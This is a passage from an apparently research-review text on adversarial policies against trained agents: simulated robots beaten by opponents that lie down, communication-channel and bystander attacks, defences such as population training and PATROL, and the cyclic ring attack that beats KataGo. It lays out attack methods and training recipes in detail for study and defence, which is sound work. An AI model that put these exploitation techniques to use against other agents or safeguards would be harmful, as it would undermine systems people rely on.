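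The cheap-talk victim can ignore the writer without doing worse, but some readers can't. Teams without any communication scored lower in all three of Blumenkamp and Prorok's tasks, and a language model can't finish a solution without reading what comes before. Those readers have to learn which parts to trust. They have succeeded so far against opponents with short horizons. The selfish agent trained against a frozen team, and the polluter scored points only for fooling the current agent. An adversary that trained on complete runs of either kind of retraining, as the cheap-talk adversary did, would be a much harder test.

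## Simulated robots that win by lying down

In the message experiments, the adversary wrote directly into the victim's input. A simulated wrestler or goalkeeper can influence its opponent's input only by moving its own body, but Gleave and colleagues found that this can be enough to win. In one of their games, a blocker that drops to the ground and never stands up beats a trained runner 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a blocker trained in the normal way.

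### Turning the game into a one-player problem

When two players learn at once, neither has a stable problem to solve, because each one's best policy changes whenever the other's does. Gleave and colleagues avoided this by freezing the victim. Makers of safety-critical systems usually do the same, since they test a network and then stop changing it. The next state of the game still depends on both players:

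next state ~ T( s, a, b ), where b ~ π( s )

Here s is the current state, a is the adversary's action, b is the victim's action, T is the physics of the game, and π is the victim's policy. The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from". Because π is fixed, the victim is in effect part of the physics, as it was for the learned adversaries in poker.

Suppose that a runner in a certain state steps left with probability 0.9, and that stepping left beside a sprawled adversary makes it fall 80% of the time, while stepping right never does. The adversary can then make the runner fall with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by sprawling in that state. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can discover this by trial and error, without access to the runner's weights or activations.

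The researchers trained the adversary with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. It trained for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps, so the adversary needed less than 3% as much training.

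### Four games

Trapit Bansal and colleagues created the games and released the trained victims in 2018. Each victim learned by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Its network receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, along with the positions of its opponent's joints.

| Game | What the victim has to do | What the adversary has to do | Victims |
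|---|---|---|---:|
| Kick and Defend | Kick a ball between the goalposts | Keep the ball out and stay near the goal | 3 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Run past the opponent to a finish line | Stop the runner | 1 |
| Sumo Humans | Stay standing until the opponent falls | The same | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | The same, in a four-legged body | The same | 4 |

For each victim, the researchers trained five adversaries from different random starting points and tested the best one over 1,000 games. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary lies in a contorted position and the runner falls over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, the adversary never stands up either, and it outperformed the normal goalkeepers against most victims.

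An adversary that lies down in Sumo Humans loses at once, and there it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversaries did worse against the other two victims, winning 62% and 45% of games, which was less than normal opponents managed. A low, stable stance is also a reasonable way to play sumo, so this case is weaker evidence of an encoding exploit than the first two. The result also depends on a rule change. Bansal and colleagues counted a fall before any contact as a tie, while Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss.

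The victims had never practised against an opponent that lies on the ground, so any strange opponent might have the same effect. To test this, the researchers matched them with opponents that moved at random and opponents that did not move at all. Both kinds won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. In Kick and Defend, though, they won as many as 30% to 50% of games. Some of the kickers evidently missed often even without a competent goalkeeper, which makes the adversaries' wins in that game less impressive.

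### Blinding the runner

The most convincing experiment used a runner that couldn't see its opponent. The researchers replaced the opponent's joint positions in the runner's input with constant values typical of the start of a game, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They didn't train the adversary any further. The table shows how often each blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is blind to the blocker |
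|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it much worse against the normal blocker, but the adversary could then almost never beat it. The adversary had therefore been winning through the inputs that describe its posture, not by getting in the way, since its body still lay in the same place. Gleave and colleagues found a similar trend in the other games.

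An ideal decision-maker never does worse on average by knowing more, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner's network, however, had learned to use its opponent's position in normal play and kept using it even when that hurt its performance. The result also undermines an assumption behind self-play, that ranking players from best to worst predicts who beats whom, since the blind runner does worse than the sighted one against a normal blocker but far better against the adversary.

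Blindness is a poor defence by itself, because the normal blocker wins 78% of games against a runner that always ignores its opponent. A runner could instead ignore its opponent in a randomly chosen fraction q of games. The normal blocker would then win 47 + 31q percent of games and the adversary 86 − 85q percent. These rates are equal at q ≈ 0.34, where each blocker wins about 57%. That is well below the 86% the adversary wins when the runner never ignores it, although a new adversary trained against the mixture might do better.

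### The victims' activations under attack

The blindness test shows which inputs matter but not what they do inside the network. Gleave and colleagues therefore recorded the activations of two layers of 64 units each, or 128 numbers per time step, over 20,000 steps against each opponent. They then fitted a *Gaussian mixture* to the activations from play against one normal opponent. It describes data as a set of overlapping clouds:

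p(h) = w₁ · N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w₂₀ · N(h; μ₂₀, Σ₂₀)

Here h is the list of 128 activations, and N is the bell-shaped normal distribution in 128 dimensions, with centre μ and spread Σ. The weights w add up to 1. The researchers tried between 5 and 80 clouds and chose 20, which worked best for most victims.

The higher p(h) is, the more the activations resemble those in normal play. Researchers usually compare its logarithm, the *log-likelihood*. For a single cloud, the log-likelihood falls with the square of the distance from the centre. If a unit's activation averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the log-likelihood is 0.5 lower at an activation of 0.3 than at the centre, and 12.5 lower at 0.7.

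Games against the adversary produced the least likely activations. Other normal opponents mostly produced activations almost as likely as held-out data from the first opponent, but in Sumo Humans their activations were as unlikely as those from a random opponent. In a two-dimensional map, the activations from the adversary's games formed a separate region and were more spread out than those from the random opponent's games.

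These results fit the idea that the adversary wins by pushing the victim's activations off-distribution, but they don't prove it. The victim's activations were only slightly more likely against a random opponent than against the adversary, yet the random opponent almost never won outside Kick and Defend. Unusual activations are therefore not enough to make a victim fail. They presumably have to be unusual in a particular way, which a single likelihood score can't show.

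The fall may also cause the unusual activations, rather than result from them. The network receives the positions and velocities of the runner's own joints, so its activations will be unusual once the runner begins to fall, whatever made it stumble. Comparing activations only from timesteps before the first stumble would help to separate these two explanations. A stronger test would reset chosen activations to normal values during an attack and check whether the runner stays upright.

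### How the size of the observation matters

Classifiers tend to be easier to fool when their inputs contain more numbers, and Gleave and colleagues expected the same of simulated robots. They compared the two sumo games, where the opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the victim's input if the opponent is a humanoid and 15 if it is an ant. The adversary won far less often in the ant version.

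The robots being compared differ in body as well as in number of inputs. An ant stands on four legs and is presumably harder to topple, so the ant victims may have been safer for mechanical reasons.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) provides a cleaner comparison, using a version of the game Simple Push in which two agents move around a plane with two landmarks. One landmark is the target and the other is a decoy, and only the defender knows which is which. The aggressor scores more when it is near the target and the defender is far away. Adversaries trained against frozen victims in this game did no better than the victims' usual opponents.

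The researchers then added a channel through which each agent could send one of 50 symbols to the other. As in the cheap-talk experiments, the symbols had no effect on movement or rewards. The attack now worked with 50 or more symbols but failed with fewer than 25. The physics hadn't changed, so the added inputs must have made the difference.

The adversary's role matters as well as size. With the channel in place, an adversary that played the defender scored almost twice as much as a normal defender after 25 million steps. One that played the aggressor needed about 20 million steps to match a normal aggressor. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this is because the aggressor has to watch the defender to work out where the target is, which makes it easier to mislead than a victim that already knows.

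### Retraining the runner

The obvious remedy is to unfreeze the victim and train it against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner in two ways, once against the adversary alone and once against a random mix of the adversary and the normal blocker. Both methods cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. The runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to handle the normal blocker. The runner trained on the mix kept most of its skill but lost to the normal blocker in 57% of games, roughly ten percentage points more than before.

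Retraining did not protect the runners against new adversaries. When the researchers repeated the attack against the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they could also beat the original runner. They too lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, which the first adversary had never touched.

Gleave and colleagues saw some promise in this, because the adversary apparently could no longer win by confusing the runner. Tripping is closer to ordinary blocking. A competent runner should be able to avoid a body on the ground, so the retrained runners still had a weakness. It may have been in how they moved rather than in how they encoded their opponent's posture. Blinding them to the new adversaries would test this.

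### Training against a population

Training against one adversary may give a victim too little variety. Czempin and Gleave trained each victim against a population of n opponents with the same design but different random starting weights. Training alternated between the victim and its opponents, and every network received the same number of steps. The whole process therefore took n + 1 times as much compute as training the victim alone. Victims trained for 25 million steps, and new adversaries then attacked the frozen victims for up to 50 million.

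The experiments used Simple Push with its 50 symbols and Laser Tag, in which two agents on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. In Laser Tag, adversaries overtook the average self-play victim in fewer than 15 million training steps, although some self-play victims were hard to beat. Adversaries needed almost twice as long to overtake victims that had trained with 80 opponents. This defence is inefficient because it increases the defender's training from 25 million steps to 81 × 25 = 2,025 million, while the attacker needs perhaps 15 million more.

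Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, the average score of the adversaries fell after 20 million steps, probably because the adversaries' training was unstable. By the end of the experiment, self-play was the more robust method as measured by average score.

The defence worked better in Simple Push. Training with two opponents took three times the usual computation and made victims significantly harder to exploit, while using 4, 8 or 16 opponents made no clear difference. Adversaries gained an advantage only after training for at least as many steps as the victim had, and the advantage was still small after twice as many. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents a victim needs depends on how many broadly different strategies a game allows, which is only a handful in Simple Push, and not directly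 on the size of the game's inputs. If they are right, the defence could be practical even in visually complex games, but two small games are not enough to establish this.

They also point out that a defender may be able to limit the number of steps an attacker can train for, for example by restricting access to the victim over the internet. In that case, even a modest delay is useful.

### Adversaries that see the victim's activations

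An attacker who can see inside the victim needs less practice. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested this in a simulated football game where each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 victims for 50 million steps, first against a scripted opponent and then against one another. Each adversary then received extra numbers from its victim's network at every step, alongside the usual view of the pitch:

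- One kind received the probabilities of the victim's 19 possible actions and the victim's estimate of its future score.
- A second kind received the activations of the layer from which the victim computes both of these.
- A third kind received all of this information.
- A control group saw only the pitch.

All three kinds with inside information did significantly better than the control group. The two that saw activations did best, playing as well after 5 million steps as the control group did after 50 million.

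This doesn't necessarily mean that the adversaries found faults in the victim's learned representation. An adversary that knows what its opponent is about to do can counter even a sensible move. The victims had also been rewarded for predictable play in the last half of their training, which makes their moves easier to forecast. The victim's estimate of its own score is useful too. Because the game is roughly zero-sum, the adversary can reverse the sign to get a good estimate of its own prospects without learning one. The activations contain both kinds of information, so the adversaries' advantage could come from either.

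Casper and colleagues argue that the technique favours defenders, who can always inspect their own networks, while most attackers can't inspect their target's. In an earlier version of the work, *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman tested this defensive use by training simulated walking and hopping robots while adversaries disturbed their movements. They then tried 64 combinations of robot mass and ground friction. The table shows the average scores across all of them.

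| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---:|---:|
| No adversary | 902 | 673 |
| Adversaries without inside information | 914 | 645 |
| Adversaries that saw actions and activations | 1,019 | 716 |

The last row is the best for both robots, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the four comparisons with the other rows was significant at the usual 5% level, the one between the two kinds of adversary for Hopper. The robots were also tested against altered physics, not new adversaries, so the experiment doesn't show that they had become harder to exploit.

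Attackers without access to the victim's network can train a substitute for it. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, trained a second network to copy the victim's behaviour while the adversary was learning, and used it to predict the victim's actions in situations the adversary had not yet tried. They also trained the copy to play well against the adversary, which made it a stronger opponent to train against than the victim itself. They report higher rates of wins and ties than earlier methods in the four robot games, and that retraining victims against these adversaries made them more resilient to adversaries trained with other methods.

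### Attacks with a partial view

The adversaries so far could see the whole game. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studied adversaries that see only part of it. In the main game, the victim controls slow predators that chase faster prey controlled by the adversary. Predators are hidden from the prey either at random or when they are beyond a certain distance. In a second game, a forest conceals the agents inside it.

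The method trains a separate policy for each number of predators that a prey can see. With three predators, there are four policies, covering zero to three visible predators. Some of these situations are rare, so their policies have little experience to learn from. In one setting, a prey saw all three predators 65% of the time and none of them only 4% of the time. The method copies some experience from each situation to similar ones, with more going to the rare ones. Without this sharing, the attack performed worse with separate policies than with a single one.

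The attack reduced the predators' success to between 52% and 59% of its normal level, depending on how the view was restricted, and took about 2.4% as long as training the victims. But the normal level was measured against prey that moved at a fixed speed in a fixed direction and changed course only after collisions, and almost any competent prey would be harder to catch.

A test against hand-programmed predators gives better evidence of exploitation. With a quarter of the observations hidden, trained predators caught the simple prey in 90% of games and the adversarial prey in 58%. The hand-programmed predators caught the simple prey in 26% of games and the adversarial prey in 31%. The adversarial prey had thus learned something that worked against the trained predators but did not help them avoid capture in general.

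The prey's learned strategy looks quite ordinary. The prey fled to the edge of the map at full speed, stayed there and tried to slip past any predator that approached. The attack worked even when the prey couldn't see the predators, so it didn't depend on reacting to them. Ma and colleagues show that the predators' activations differed from those in normal play, but this evidence has the same limits as in the robot games. The trained predators may simply have had little practice at catching prey near the edge.

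Hiding information from the attacker sometimes helped it. In games with two prey and three predators, trained predators caught prey in 62.6% of games when the attacking prey had a full view and in 57.9% when a quarter of that view was hidden. Ma and colleagues suggest that the smaller input made the attacker's learning problem simpler.

### Attacks by bystanders

An adversary doesn't have to be the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents that take no part in the victim's task and affect it only through the shared surroundings. They tested these neutral agents in the strategy video game StarCraft II, where groups of units fight each other, and in a driving simulator.

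Such an attacker may not know what the victim's reward is, so it can't simply reverse the sign. Peng and colleagues instead rewarded the neutral agents for two common routes to failure, damage to the victim and delays to its task. The agents usually see only part of the game, so another network estimates the reward at each step from what they can see. It learns by reducing

( R − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₗ) )²

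where r₁ to rₗ are its estimates for the l steps of a game. R is the final result, which is zero if the victim completed its task and a large number if it failed. The network thereby learns to divide a single outcome among the steps that led to it.

| Task | Victim's success without attack | Under attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| StarCraft II, one soldier on each side | 100% | 4% |
| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
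| Eight soldiers on each side | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units on each side | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Driving through an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The drops are large, but we can't tell from these figures whether the neutral agents misled the victims or only obstructed them. In the intersection test, for example, three adversarial cars shared the road with one victim, and three cars can block a fourth without exploiting its encoding. Two useful controls would be neutral agents that move at random and a victim that can't see the neutral agents.

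### Defences in later work

Both of these later papers also tested defences. Ma and colleagues retrained their predators against adversaries for five rounds, but this did not stop the attack. Continued fine-tuning during play helped only a little. They also gave the victim a set of policies to switch between. This had almost no effect when the adversary had trained against the whole set. When it had trained against only a third of them, the attack became about 13% less effective on average across 30 settings, though slightly more effective in four of them. They recommend replacing the policies regularly and making them as different from one another as possible.

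Peng and colleagues found that retraining raised a StarCraft II team's success under attack from 0% to 80% on one map, but lowered its success without an attack from 95% to 35%. This forgetting was far worse than that of the runner that practised against both kinds of blocker. They also tested two existing defences, CAMP and PATROL. CAMP was designed to counter attackers who tamper with a victim's observations. PATROL, from 2023, is a form of adversarial training that aims to bring a victim closer to equilibrium play in two-player games.

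| Defence and task | Under attack, undefended | Under attack, defended | Without attack, defended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CAMP, one soldier on each side | 4% | 6% | 100% |
| CAMP, intersection | 28% | 44% | 82% |
| PATROL, one soldier on each side | 4% | 82% | 98% |

CAMP did little in StarCraft II, which is not surprising, since the neutral agents don't tamper with observations. PATROL protected the victim well and barely harmed its normal play. Its success rate fell to 38% when the attackers were retrained with a different density of adversaries, but that was still far better than with no defence.

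The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a broader family of defences in which an agent trains alongside an opponent that disturbs it, and the two improve in turn. In games where the players' interests partly coincide, an opponent rewarded only for the agent's failure can simply stop cooperating, and practice against that may teach the agent little.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) restricts the adversary to avoid this. It has to play a best response to some policy, so there must be at least one partner or opponent with whom its behaviour would make sense. In symbols, the attack searches for

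the π₀ that minimises U( π_A, π_V ), where π_A is a best response to π₀

Here U is the victim's score, π_V is the victim's policy, π_A is the adversary's policy, and π₀ is an imagined player that the adversary responds to. In the defensive version, the victim trains to raise U at the same time.

The restriction would not have stopped the robots from lying down. In a zero-sum game, the policy that hurts a victim most is by definition a best response to that victim, so the search can satisfy the restriction by setting π₀ equal to π_V. If the runner falls over when it sees the blocker lying down, then lying down is a rational policy for the blocker.

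## How a weak Go program beats a superhuman one

The simulated robots were fairly clumsy, and a much stronger agent might not lose to an opponent that plays badly. Go is a good test because its best programs have been stronger than any human since about 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. One adversary, which a novice can beat, won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

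### The rules that matter

Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19×19. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to it are its *liberties*. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A single stone in the open has four liberties, so the opponent needs four moves to capture it.

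Players call a group *dead* once it can no longer escape capture. They usually leave it on the board, because they have better uses for their moves. A player can also pass, and the game ends when both pass in succession. People then agree which groups are dead, remove them and count the score.

Programs need a scoring rule that doesn't depend on the players agreeing. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in a region that borders only their stones. Empty points in a region that borders both colours score for neither player. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

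### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, works much like AlphaZero. Its network receives the stone positions, the recent moves and the rules in force, such as the scoring method. It also receives features that a conventional algorithm computes from the board, including liberty counts and the stones that a player could capture in a *ladder*. A ladder is a chase in which each side has only one sensible move per turn, and it can run diagonally across the whole board. The computed features compensate for known weaknesses of Go networks, which had often misjudged ladders and occasionally overlooked the capture of a very large group.

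As in AlphaZero, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning, and a tree search combines the two. The search repeatedly walks down the tree of possible moves until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. At each of KataGo's own turns, the walk takes the move with the highest value of

average value + α · p · √N / (1 + n)

The average covers all the positions examined so far after that move, and p is the probability the network gives the move. N is the number of times the search has continued from the current position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and α is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search takes the move that looks worst for KataGo.

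Researchers measure search in *visits* per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional using its network alone and overtakes the best humans at about 128 visits.

### Training against a fixed KataGo

As in the robot games, the researchers froze the victim and rewarded the adversary for beating it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary's network was the same type as KataGo's but much smaller, and used about a fiftieth of the computation per position. It started from random weights and learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

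The adversary also searches ahead, but an ordinary search would be a poor way to find traps. It uses one network for both players, so it assumes that the opponent judges positions as the searching program does. The researchers changed this by having the search draw the victim's moves from KataGo's own network:

victim's move ~ p( move | position ), as given by KataGo's network

Suppose a trap works unless KataGo makes one particular reply, which its network plays only 5% of the time. A search that assumes the best reply values the trap at 0, but one that samples KataGo's replies values it at about 0.95, and the adversary learns to set it.

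This method treats KataGo as if it did no search. The researchers also tried a more exact version that runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree, but the computation required grows in proportion to the victim's visits. They therefore trained with the faster method, even against victims that searched heavily.

A network with random weights would lose almost every game against a superhuman opponent and learn little from the results. The adversary therefore started against early versions of KataGo, whose training history is public, and moved to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the final network, the researchers gradually raised KataGo's search from 1 to 131,072 visits, requiring a 75% win rate for most of these steps. The adversary also learned from its losses because it was trained with KataGo's method, which includes side tasks such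 as predicting who will own each point at the end of the game.

The researchers trained two main adversaries. The first wins by inducing KataGo to pass, and the second by capturing a ring of stones.

| | Pass adversary | Cyclic adversary | KataGo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training games | 92,000 | 1.0 million | 56.6 million |
| Computation (days on one V100 processor) | 20.4 | 2,223 | at least 15,881 |
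| Share of KataGo's computation | 0.13% | 14.0% | 100% |

The cyclic adversary used a substantial amount of computation, 14% as much as KataGo, although it played fewer than 2% as many games. Most of that computation went to the victim's long searches late in training. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against a victim with 4,096 visits.

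### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

The pass adversary takes one corner of the board, leaves the rest to KataGo and scatters a few stones there. KataGo, far ahead by human standards, passes. The adversary passes too, and the game ends with the stray stones still on the board.

This can reverse the result. Suppose Black, the adversary, owns 120 points in a corner and has five stray stones elsewhere. White has 60 stones, and the remaining 176 points are empty and connected to one another.

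| | Black | White |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score if people remove the five dead stones | 120 | 247.5 |
| Tromp-Taylor score | 125 | 66.5 |

Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the empty region counts for neither player because it borders both Black's five stray stones and White's stones. White could still win easily by playing on and capturing the stray stones, but loses by passing.

The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move before passing, its network gave it at least a 99.5% chance of winning and predicted it would win by about 134 points on average. It then passed and lost by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network predicted a win in 98.6% of cases, close to the actual 98.8%, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions correctly.

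Some Go players considered this a technicality, because KataGo would have won under human scoring. They also suspected that KataGo had passed because its settings made it behave like a polite human player. But the researchers had turned those settings off. KataGo's input specified the scoring rules, and its training had included them at least as often as any other set. Wu estimated their share at a few per cent of the training data, or 10% to 20% if one includes rule sets that differ only in minor ways. (The researchers' version of the rules removes stray stones automatically if they lie inside groups that the opponent could never capture, even if their owner always passed. KataGo's groups didn't yet meet that condition.)

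The objection is still partly right, since a different scoring rule would have prevented these losses. But it doesn't explain why the network predicted a large win under the rules it was given. Wang and colleagues suggest that the positions were very different from those in self-play, where neither player scatters hopeless stones and then passes.

The weakness is also easy to remove. With just 8 visits, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the adversary's usual search, but 88% when the adversary modelled KataGo's search exactly. From 32 visits on, the adversary couldn't exploit it. With a simple patch that forbids KataGo to pass while it still has moves to make outside its secure territory, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

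### Capturing a ring of stones

The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo. The new adversary first learned to capture large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. This worked against the network without search but hardly ever against a victim searching with 4,096 visits. About halfway through training, the adversary switched mainly to capturing rings, and near the end it learned to win consistently against strong search as well.

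A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the adversary played White:

1. White opened badly. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90%, and a strong human in the same position would also have had a large advantage.
2. At move 20, White began to build a small square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead. Elsewhere White mostly played near the edges and left the centre to Black.
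3. At move 74, White started to use the four "dead" stones to surround the black stones around them. This took more than 100 moves. Meanwhile Black's stones linked up into a closed ring, with White's small group inside and more white stones gathering outside.
4. Just before move 189, Black could still have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. KataGo played elsewhere, and White's next move made the capture unavoidable.
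5. The game continued for another 109 moves, but Black had no way to recover.

Even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the move that would have saved the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the ring is captured. The adversary wins by a lot because capturing the ring turns a big block of KataGo's stones into the adversary's territory. When the attack fails, it also loses by a lot. In ten games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, against a victim using 4,096 visits, the adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5.

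The ring also needs space. The adversary trained on boards as small as 7×7, but it builds rings and wins only on boards 12×12 or larger.

### Why more search doesn't save KataGo

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of the following tests.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
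| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

These figures are for KataGo without the passing patch, so the adversary was not exploiting a side effect of the patch. With the patch, the adversary won 100% of games against the network alone and 95.7% against 4,096 visits. The last two rows are less precise because each covers only 50 games. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% figure is about 58% to 84%. KataGo needs more than an hour per move to search 10 million visits on good consumer hardware, which is far too long for ordinary use.

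Averaging over many positions doesn't correct KataGo's mistake, because its network overestimates the ring's safety in nearly all of them. To correct it, the search has to look far enough ahead to reach the capture. Suppose the adversary needs four more moves, and each gets 1% of the visits to the position before it because the network rates it as pointless. Then only one visit in 100 million reaches the capture. A real search would give those moves more visits once the network's evaluations began to show the danger, but they show little of it until the capture is close.

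The researchers tested this on the last position that KataGo could have won in each of ten lost games. KataGo had chosen the wrong move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it preferred a correct move in eight. The same kind of position was harder when it came from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five of the positions tested, even with a billion visits for each.

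The adversary had apparently learned to set deeper traps. In 25 wins by an earlier version against weaker search, the adversary captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 wins by the final version against 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. The comparison is imperfect because the sample contained only wins, and shallower traps against strong search would have ended in defeats.

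The adversary did best when its own search used 128 to 600 visits; more didn't help and may have hurt. Its main limitation seems to be its model of KataGo. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, and in five of those nine it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. When it modelled KataGo's search as well as its network, it found the right move in all five, although one required 100,000 simulated visits.

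### Other programs, expert humans and beginners

To test whether the attack depends on accidental details of one network's weights, the researchers matched the cyclic adversary with two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted the moves KataGo would make.

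The human results are more convincing. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move and won 14 of 15 games against someone else's KataGo bot on an online Go server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional could expect to beat any opponent. Other players then used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

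Pelrine built a small group, let the program surround it, then surrounded the resulting ring himself and secured the capture before the program reacted. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. This method requires skill, but it doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. Its success shows that the weakness covers a family of positions that a person can recognise.

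The adversaries beat KataGo, which beats top professionals, but they are poor Go players. A Go novice on the team beat both the pass adversary and the cyclic adversary, playing either colour. The team also ran the cyclic adversary on the online server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It modelled its human opponents as if they were KataGo, which may have made it lose some games.

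The adversary beat KataGo but lost to a novice, so it had not become stronger than KataGo in general. For this reason, the researchers don't regard their success as simply a faster way to train a Go program.

### Wu's explanation: counting around a ring

In an online discussion of the attack, Wu proposed a reason why rings cause trouble. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, so each layer computes new numbers for a point on the board mainly from the 3×3 block of points around it. Information about a distant stone therefore has to travel from neighbour to neighbour through many layers. Wu suggested that the network estimates a group's liberties by passing a running total along its stones, with each stone adding its own liberties.

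A simplified version shows how this could go wrong. Number the stones of a group in order, count each liberty at only one of the stones it touches, and start every total at zero. At each step,

new total at stone i = liberties at stone i + old total at stone i − 1

In a straight row of twelve stones with two liberties, the first stone has no stone before it. The total at the far end reaches 2 within twelve steps and stays there. A similar total running the other way supplies the information missing at the remaining stones. The method also works for a branching group, because each liberty still reaches a given stone by only one route.

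In a ring, stone 1 comes after stone 12, so the totals never stop growing:

| Steps | Total at the end of a 12-stone row | Total at any stone of a 12-stone ring |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 2 | 4 |
| 36 | 2 | 6 |

After 24 steps, every liberty has gone around the ring twice. The ring's total is the same as that of a group that would take four more moves to capture, but the opponent needs only two. Stopping after twelve steps would correct the total for this ring but make the totals for longer groups too low.

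A conventional program avoids the problem by keeping a list of the stones it has already visited. According to another comment in the same discussion, programmers often forget this check, and their code then works on branching structures but fails on loops. Tracking visited stones would take up some of a neural network's capacity and be harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training would do little to favour the more complicated method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are extremely common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

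Wu's best evidence is that in many positions the network misjudged, the misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded. The network fails when the surrounding stones link back to themselves, whether most of the liberties are inside or outside. This answers a commentator who doubted the explanation because KataGo can solve other problems with liberties inside a group. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by hand, and all three badly misjudged rings. All three use convolutional networks and learned by self-play, so the comparison can't show whether the architecture or the training is responsible.

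These tests show that the closed ring matters, but they don't show that the network adds up liberties repeatedly. It could have learned a cruder rule, such as that a closed wall of stones is usually safe. That rule would also fail on rings and work again once the ring was broken.

A further difficulty is that KataGo's input already includes liberty counts for the current position, computed by a conventional algorithm, so the network doesn't need to recount the two liberties in the toy example. It does need to judge whether a group with more liberties will survive the next ten moves, and its faulty totals may affect that judgement. This would fit with KataGo's predictions often collapsing only when the ring is almost out of liberties. KataGo also has *global pooling*, which summarises activations from the whole board at once, so information doesn't have to travel only from neighbour to neighbour.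 But this summary doesn't by itself show which liberties belong to which group.

Wu is more than 70% confident that the explanation is broadly right, and that a convolutional network learned a simple method because rings were rare in its training. He notes that KataGo evaluated many rings more accurately after he added some to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new ring attack that still beat the May 2024 version.

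### KataGo's activations on rings

Wang and colleagues looked for the fault inside the network by comparing its activations on pairs of almost identical positions. In one position the stones formed a ring, and in the other the researchers had broken the ring by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones, or by moving a stone one space. They chose changes that left the score, the best move and the safety of every group almost unchanged. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions in some pairs very differently.

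There were three such pairs, one constructed and two based on real games. In a fourth pair, used as a control, the ring was already broken, so swapping the stones changed neither the ring nor the state of the game.

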